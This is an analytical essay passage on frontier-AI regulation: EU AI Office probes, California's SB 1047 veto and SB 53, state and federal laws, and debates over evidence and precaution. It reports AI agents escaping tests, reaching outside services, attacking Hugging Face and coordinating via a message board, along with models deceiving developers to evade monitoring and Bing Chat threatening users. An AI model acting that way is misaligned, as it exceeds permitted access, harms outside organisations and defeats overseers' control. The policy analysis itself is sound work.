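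The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the summer's escapes, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On 6 November the office asked how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

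According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission had no power to fine OpenAI at the time, so the failure to report is weak evidence about how well an enforceable duty would work.

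By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent the two companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

The AI Office may struggle to investigate such cases. It had about 125 staff in October, and its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export controls. In November several organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for the capacity to verify companies' claims about their models, because the strictest duties depend heavily on what companies declare.

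Any case will also have to settle whether the Act covers testing. Four members of the Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the exemption for research and testing before release leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market.

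The text gives the Commission some support, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it had planned a closed test. The Commission could more easily make its case about GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and was already on sale, than about the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

Under the official's narrower reading, the Commission could act after an escape, when the harm may already have happened, but would find it hard to require better isolation beforehand. The Parliament and Council could remove the doubt by applying the duties on isolation and incident reporting to models in testing and keeping the rest of the research exemption.

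## California's frontier AI bills and the US laws that followed

California's legislature passed two bills on the most advanced AI models, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence. SB 53, which he signed on 29 September 2025, mainly requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Both bills concern cyberattacks, AI systems that act without supervision, and AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

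### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (ten times the EU's threshold) at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The cost condition would have narrowed the bill's reach as computing prices fell. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million one year and prices then halved, a model would need more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to be covered.

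The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered the same level of harm from an AI system that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime for a person, as well as other grave harms of similar severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so it contained a simple test of marginal risk.

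Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the thresholds.

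The strictest provision banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

Legislators had already softened the bill by dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

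### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Its rules did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and they applied strict standards even to basic functions performed by a large model. The bill was also not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

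Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Both criticisms can be true, because a threshold based on computing power can be too broad and too narrow at once. But Newsom's concern about small models was a reason to widen the bill. His concern about uses made sense for an AI system that screens job applicants, but much less for biological weapons or hacking, where the danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its developer sells it for.

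Newsom's point about evidence was stronger. By September 2024, neither hacking tests nor early studies of whether AI could help with biological weapons had shown much danger. Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill. That was a reason to consider their forecasts, but it didn't replace measurements. Newsom didn't say what evidence would have been enough.

He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The laws he signed that month included AB 2655 and AB 2839, on election deepfakes, and a federal judge's later rulings against them show that a rule can be poorly drafted even when there is good evidence of the risk.

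### How much evidence should come first?

The veto became part of a wider argument over "evidence-based" AI policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy, meaning rules that are costly or hard to reverse. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set a stricter condition. He wanted governments to keep existing regulation until they understood the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems.

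Both passages appear in the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from it.

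Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is harder to detect. A good safety record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster, which contributed to engineers neglecting warnings before its tenth launch. And AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who would have to find evidence against them.

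These biases mostly hide harm, but others can exaggerate it. A company may overstate how dangerous its model is because a dangerous model sounds powerful, and journalists are more likely to report an agent's escape than a million uneventful runs. A legislator therefore can't tell from biased evidence whether the true risk is higher or lower than it looks.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to delaying tactics by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print three similar statements side by side: a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues. The comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that Lofgren was wrong, since people may say the evidence is thin because they want to delay a rule or because it really is thin.

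Casper and colleagues also found that five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies. These ties are a reason to examine the argument more carefully, but they don't refute it.

### Substantive and process rules

A stronger argument from Casper and colleagues, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that waiting won't make evidence public if companies hold it. How a government should respond to missing evidence then depends on the type of rule.

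A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, while a process rule limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. If nobody knows whether an ingredient is harmful, a government may have good reason to postpone a ban, but the same uncertainty is a reason to require the label, which helps people find out.

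Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives for process rules. Some would require developers to register their most advanced models with a government, including models they don't intend to release. Developers would also have to assess risks, get an independent assessment, document their computing resources and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Other objectives would protect whistleblowers and let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully met nine of the objectives and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

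Under this classification, most of SB 1047's provisions were process rules, including its requirements for audits, a published protocol and incident reports. Its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was a substantive rule. An evidence-based objection to the ban was therefore much weaker when applied to the rest of the bill.

The distinction between process duties and rules about conduct is less clear in practice. If courts compare companies' safety documents, a company with weaker safeguards than its competitors may lose a lawsuit, so a rule about documents can end up governing conduct. A requirement to report whether a shutdown procedure exists is a process duty, but SB 1047 would have required developers to have one.

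The two sides are also closer than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors set a high standard only for highly committal policy, and they also called for model registration and incident reporting, though they didn't specify what regulators should do. Casado's condition is harder to reconcile with Casper and colleagues' proposal, because a government that keeps existing rules until it understands the marginal risk may never get the information it needs to do so.

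### Is the burden negligible?

Casper and colleagues call the downside of process rules "practically negligible" in only one case, when a government sets a registration threshold badly and some companies have to do paperwork that nobody intended. The phrase is fair for that kind of paperwork. For the 15 objectives as a whole, they claim only that the burden is generally much lighter than that of substantive rules, and that large developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding work.

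Compliance can take up a much larger share of revenue at a small company than at a large one. To use invented figures, if compliance took ten full-time employees who each cost $300,000 a year, the $3 million would be 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 15% for a start-up that earns $20 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, but the exemption would also cover any that build a dangerous model.

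Process rules have other drawbacks. If a company can be fined for breaking its own published safety plan, it has a reason to promise little. Officials also need time and expertise to read what companies send them, so a government that collects risk assessments without enough qualified staff burdens companies for little benefit.

Another objection is that reports will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that action was needed. That is a good answer when the information is sound, but less reassuring if officials misread an ambiguous test result, which is a real possibility given how unclear the tests on biological weapons have been.

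They make a good case that process rules need less evidence than substantive ones, but they don't show that every process rule is cheap. An independent assessment of each new model would cost far more than registration.

### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern advanced AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, also co-authored *A Path*, and Bommasani was a lead writer of the study. The study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

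The report took a middle course by counting simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, alongside observed harms. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode, for example, to predict that it would do great damage. Some forecasts therefore deserve trust, but a bomb's effects are easier to forecast than an AI model's behaviour, because physicists understand bombs much better than AI researchers understand their models.

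The report also asked policymakers to focus on marginal risk, as Casado had, but it didn't recommend waiting until that risk was known. It recommended rules that would produce evidence, such as public disclosure, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. Under this approach, which it called "trust but verify", companies should design many of the safeguards because they know their models best, but outsiders should check their claims. The report noted that tobacco and oil companies had kept important findings to themselves, though it did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

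They also noted how much had changed since the veto. By June 2025, several companies had warned that their models were close to giving meaningful help with dangerous biology, and AI agents had become more capable. Newsom had wanted this kind of evidence about trends, although companies had published much of it voluntarily.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 put many of these recommendations into law. The table compares it with SB 1047, using the text in *California SB 53* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

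| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies covered | Any developer of a covered model | Any developer of a covered model, but most duties require annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties or, for most categories, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
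| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but large developers must follow their own published framework |
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
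| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The new law also added duties. Every developer of a covered model must publish a report with basic facts, such as the intended uses, when it releases the model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments in the report. Every three months, they must normally also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must not make materially false statements about how they manage these risks.

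*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists the provisions removed to satisfy opponents. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, applied the stricter duties starting at $100 million in revenue, allowed penalties of up to $10 million, and protected contractors who reported wrongdoing. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

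Two of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, so it can miss a small, specialised model, and its duties don't depend on how people use a model. Legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need another law. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of companies, which suggests that SB 1047's strictness contributed more to its veto than its threshold did.

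SB 53 still contains a substantive limit, but each large company writes its own. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model above some level of risk, releasing it anyway breaks the law. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Smaller developers have fewer duties, and the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

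The law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### What SB 53 has produced so far

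SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The public can read companies' safety frameworks and their reports on new models, but large developers already published similar documents voluntarily, and an ordinary system card can satisfy the reporting duty. The law's main effect on disclosure is that companies must keep publishing and face a penalty for misleading statements.

Outsiders can't tell how much companies have reported under the confidential part of the law. Companies send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymised summary of incidents is due to the legislature and governor from 1 January 2027, so there was still no official count in December 2026. This secrecy weakens Casper and colleagues' argument for process rules. They expect documentation to improve companies'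 behaviour because the public and courts can examine it, but only a few officials can examine these reports and summaries.

Enforcement would be easier to see because only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek a penalty, and he must do so in court. His suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack instead relies on laws that are not specific to AI.

The definition of a reportable incident may explain part of the law's limited role in that case. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) initially summarises the duty as reporting "any safety incidents", but the statute covers only four kinds. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic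 risk. A regulator could call the agents' use of a shared message board deception, but OpenAI could reply that the agents had not deceived anyone or made a catastrophe more likely.

SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. If SB 1047 had been in force and covered the model, a report on the internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May could have been due by about 3 June, more than five weeks before the attack.

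A report might not have prevented the attack, and OpenAI's staff might have decided that the first escape didn't meet the definition. But the process rules that legislators weakened would have been more useful in this case than the ban they dropped on releasing dangerous models. The ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so it would probably have made no difference.

Some opponents of the stricter bill, SB 1047, have since moved towards it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked how to require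 outside evaluators, independent verification of safety frameworks and a "kill switch", and how to make companies report more loss-of-control incidents. SB 1047 had contained versions of most of these measures.

Newsom had much better evidence in 2026 than at the time of the veto, so his change of position doesn't prove that the veto was a mistake. But that evidence came from break-ins at real organisations, and SB 53 had been in force for only about six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

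### Other states and the federal government

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three states' laws as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It supports this approach as a starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

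New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration starts in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Registration is one of the 15 objectives, and SB 53 doesn't require it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 had proposed. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

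California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed another approach to verification, in which the state would have approved private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. The original version would also have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Private certifiers could hire specialists more easily than a state agency. But if developers can choose their certifier, a lenient one may attract the most business, and protection from lawsuits would leave victims of its mistakes with less legal recourse. Newsom's September order shows that California still had no general requirement for independent verification.

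The federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. SB 53 does not require an outside auditor, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

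The proposed federal Frontier AI Act would block state laws for three years, halting some of this state experimentation. A single national standard would spare companies several sets of similar duties. SB 53 already allows for this in part, because California can accept federal incident reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. But Congress could adopt weaker rules that states can't correct. ARI's criticism of SB 53 would then matter more, because if the national law had the same gaps, there would be no stricter state law to compare it with.

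Three years is also a long time for rules to stay fixed. The length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 23-fold or 200-fold during the block, depending on which of the UK AI Security Institute's two estimated rates holds. A federal law could reduce this problem by letting a regulator update its definitions, or by ending the block early if Congress failed to review the law on time.

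## Arguments for waiting and for acting early

The dispute over how much evidence a law such as SB 1047 needs is part of a wider argument about risks that may turn out not to exist. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail against restricting AI on the basis of forecasts. They predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws. Their case has three premises: nobody can estimate the probability of the most extreme risks, a state needs a strong justification before it limits people's freedom, and a more resilient society is better off whatever happens.

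The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a direct reply. The group, which forecasts AI progress, expects AI systems to begin improving themselves, with dramatic results, within 2 to 10 years.

### Probabilities without a basis

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should use the published probabilities of an AI catastrophe in cost-benefit calculations. They argue that these probabilities are personal judgements, because there are no similar past events or precise model to base them on. An insurer, by comparison, can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. The published probabilities of an AI catastrophe often differ by orders of magnitude.

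Narayanan and Kapoor's term "speculative risk" depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. An analyst who puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10% is mostly uncertain about decisions that nobody has made yet, which no measurement can settle. The asteroid risk was speculative, unlike the risk of nuclear war, because the true risk might have been zero. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers did not intend, as speculative because research could show that the assumptions behind it are false.

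The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of nuclear war are not much better founded. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The Project adds that Narayanan and Kapoor take some speculative social risks seriously too. For example, they worry that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that and AI might strengthen trust instead.

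This reply shows that the line between the two kinds of risk is blurred, but the distinction is still useful. Research might settle whether a speculative risk exists, so there is good reason to fund that research. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing so, and want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. The AI Futures Project reads their essay as advice to neglect speculative risks, but acknowledges that this is its interpretation.

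The AI Futures Project's main example of the danger of neglecting a risk is early COVID. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world usually doesn't change that fast, so the worst outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The project concludes that a government very uncertain about a danger should not act as if it were certain of being safe.

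That principle is sound, but COVID is a weak parallel for an AI takeover. By March 2020 the virus was already killing people, and earlier pandemics had shown what could follow. It was at the last of the four stages, and the two camps disagreed about how far it would spread. AI hacking was in a similar position in late 2025. The AI Futures Project also chose a case in which the worriers were right, though it mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, when they were wrong.

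Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, draws a different conclusion from the lack of probabilities. She argues that rules made in advance can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, so governments should write rules for specific uses and arrange redress, for example through insurance. Redress would work for a wrongly refused refund but not for an epidemic, because compensation can't undo deaths. Insurers also need some estimate of the probability of harm to set a premium, so insurance doesn't entirely avoid the problem of unknown probabilities.

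### Limits on freedom

Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop certain models may break this principle, but spending public money on defences against misuse does not. In their experience, many scholars who opposed SB 1047 did not share its assumptions about danger and so thought the state was overstepping its authority.

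The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns would pass this test. The two want to prevent AI from entrenching discrimination, for instance, and reasonable people disagree about that too. The reply has some force, because almost every law depends on a belief that some reasonable people reject. Applied strictly, the test would rule out far too much. It makes more sense as a matter of degree, which is how Kapoor and Narayanan presented it in 2026.

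In that later essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answer the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They give three criteria for calling an intervention extraordinary:

- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive alternative exists.
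- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of the three criteria an intervention meets, the stronger its justification must be. An emergency order banning open-weight models would meet all three. SB 53 is far less extraordinary because it went through a legislature and mostly requires documents and reports.

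In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no outsider misused them. A duty to isolate agents during tests therefore falls on the company whose agents did the damage. Under the second criterion, that duty needs less justification than a ban on releasing a model that strangers might misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay is about misuse, so it doesn't cover this kind of case.

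They also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would take great effort and soon fail. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although they require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. To keep limiting access, a government would then need increasingly intrusive controls. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

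A delay of a few months can still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. If a hospital needs three months to repair its systems, a three-month delay may be enough to protect it.

### Resilience

Resilience is a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort measures for building resilience into four groups. The first protects institutions such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds the capacity to respond, for example through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government. The third includes early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth promotes competition and open models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools.

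Narayanan and Kapoor expect the first three groups to help however AI develops. They concede that the fourth could make a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, harder to control, so their third premise holds for only part of their programme. The AI Futures Project supports several measures from the second and third groups, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

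The remaining disagreement is mainly about restrictions and how widely AI should spread. The AI Futures Project doubts that wide distribution makes it easier to respond to a shock. For example, a government can tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that relying on a few models is also dangerous, because a flaw in one of them affects every product built on it. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Both arguments can be right, because having few providers makes it easier for a government to give orders but also makes each failure larger.

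Computer security is the best historical evidence for resilience. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and defenders responded with better browsers, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws, without having to restrict access to computers. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay admits that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the harm. People could repair those sites and learn from the attacks, but the harm from biological weapons would be too great for a society to rely on learning that way.

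For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore recommend measures that work before an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These are precautions too, and they burden suppliers who have done nothing wrong. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria, the measures are somewhat extraordinary, though much less so than a ban on models. They also work against attackers who don't use AI.

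Resilience is weak in practice because governments neglect it. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a government's executive branch can give orders to a few AI companies on its own. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. A government that rejects restrictions in favor of resilience and then doesn't fund resilience gets the benefits of neither.

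### Google DeepMind's third course

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, decides which risks to work on now. The paper focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The laboratory's response to a risk depends on how severe the harm would be and whether anyone can foresee how the necessary capability would arise.

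| Kind of risk | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | Observe and mitigate | A self-driving car crashes |
| Severe harm from a foreseeable capability | Prepare safeguards now | A criminal uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Severe harm from a capability not yet in sight | Defer until there is more evidence | A superintelligent system poses dangers that nobody has identified |

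A company that follows the "observe and mitigate" approach releases a technology in stages, watches for harm and then adds safeguards against the problems it finds. Shah and colleagues prefer this for most risks because premature rules often backfire. They cite airline deregulation, which brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. But the method fails if the first incident could significantly harm humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

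Waiting to address a risk avoids effort that might go into the wrong safeguard, since safeguards are easier to design once people know how a capability works. But waiting is safe only if the evidence arrives early enough to act on. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Their approach can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general.

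### Is progress gradual enough?

The evidence for this assumption is fairly good when researchers average over many tasks. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computation. Another predicted the average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computation. Individual tasks are less predictable, but most reported jumps were under 50 points. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring over 90%. They describe two, on arithmetic word problems and on a test of reasoning about past bets, and both involved roughly ten times as much computation or more.

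But an average can hide the one skill that an attacker needs. Users may also find a way to get more out of a model that is already on sale, and Shah and colleagues admit that this would spread capabilities nobody had tested for safety.

Legislators face a bigger problem because the assumption concerns inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems start doing AI research, those inputs could grow very quickly, and progress could be smooth but still too fast for a parliament to keep up with. Shah and colleagues plan to use AI to speed up safety research as well, but a legislature can't speed up hearings and votes in the same way. Hacking capabilities were already growing severalfold within the lead time of an ordinary rule.

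Risk can jump even when capability rises smoothly, because what a system has access to can change suddenly. An early warning helps only if somebody acts on it, as OpenAI's missed warning of May 2026 shows.

One of the deferred risks already needs another look. Shah and colleagues set aside "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns during use, partly because AI systems were still poor at learning new skills from a few examples. They mentioned the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of that ability. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this model had scored 97.5% on the original version. The score removes one reason for waiting, although it doesn't show that goals drift, because a model can solve puzzles without changing its goals. Shah and colleagues asked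 researchers to keep monitoring this ability. People who decide to defer a risk should therefore state which result would end the deferral.

### The cost of acting early and of waiting

A simple model shows when it is cheaper to act before the evidence is in. A rule costs C. The risk is real with probability p, and if it is real it causes harm H. The rule averts a share *a* of the harm if it is in place early, or a smaller share *b* if it comes late. A government that acts early pays C whatever happens, while one that waits pays C only if the risk proves real. The expected costs are:

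acting early: C + p(1 − a)H

waiting: p[C + (1 − b)H]

Acting early is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > C / ((a − b)H)

The left side is the odds that the risk is real, and the right side is the cost of the rule divided by the extra harm the rule prevents by being early.

Suppose that C is 1, H is 50, an early rule averts 80% of the harm, and a late one averts 30%. The right side is then 1/25, or 0.04, so acting early is better if p is above about 4%. If the late rule instead averts 78%, the right side is 1, and acting early is better only if p is above 50%. H is the same in both cases, but the threshold is higher in the second because delay adds much less harm.

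A third option is to pay for research that shows in time whether the risk is real, and to adopt the rule only if it is. The table compares the expected costs if p is 10% and the research costs 0.05.

| Strategy | Late rule averts 30% | Late rule averts 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wait | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Buy timely evidence | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Buying evidence has the lowest cost in both columns, but it saves far more in the first. In the first column, a government without the evidence would act early at a cost of 2.0, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.9 for the research. In the second, it would wait at a cost of 1.2, so the research is worth at most 0.1.

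Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective probabilities applies only partly to this model, because a government needs to know only whether p is above the threshold. If the threshold is 4% and experts' estimates run from 10% to 40%, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The objection still holds if the estimates run from 0.1% to 40%, because some of them then fall below the threshold.

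### Where the model breaks down

The calculation assumes that an early rule works better than a late one. That may be false if drafters don't yet know what the system will look like. The European Parliament's 2017 description of a smart robot does not cover today's software agents, so a law based on it might have averted less harm than one written in 2026. When *b* is larger than *a*, waiting is the better choice at any probability.

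Very large values of H can also distort the result. If H is 50,000 instead of 50, the threshold in the first example falls from about 4% to 0.004%, and almost any imaginable disaster would justify the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that infinite values lead to absurd conclusions, and very large finite ones cause similar problems. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a rule might increase the chance of disaster in some other way, for example by leaving everyone dependent on one flawed AI model. With a very large H, even a tiny increase would outweigh the rule's cost.

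The cost C can also vary. If a government can repeal an unnecessary rule when only a fifth of its cost has been incurred, the threshold in the first example falls from about 4% to 0.8%. This supports review dates and the adaptive approach that *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends as the default for new technologies. But companies and officials get used to a rule, so repeal may be harder than its drafters expect. C also has to include benefits that the rule prevents, which are difficult to count, and it can't easily include a loss of freedom. Some people may bear most of the cost while others get the protection.

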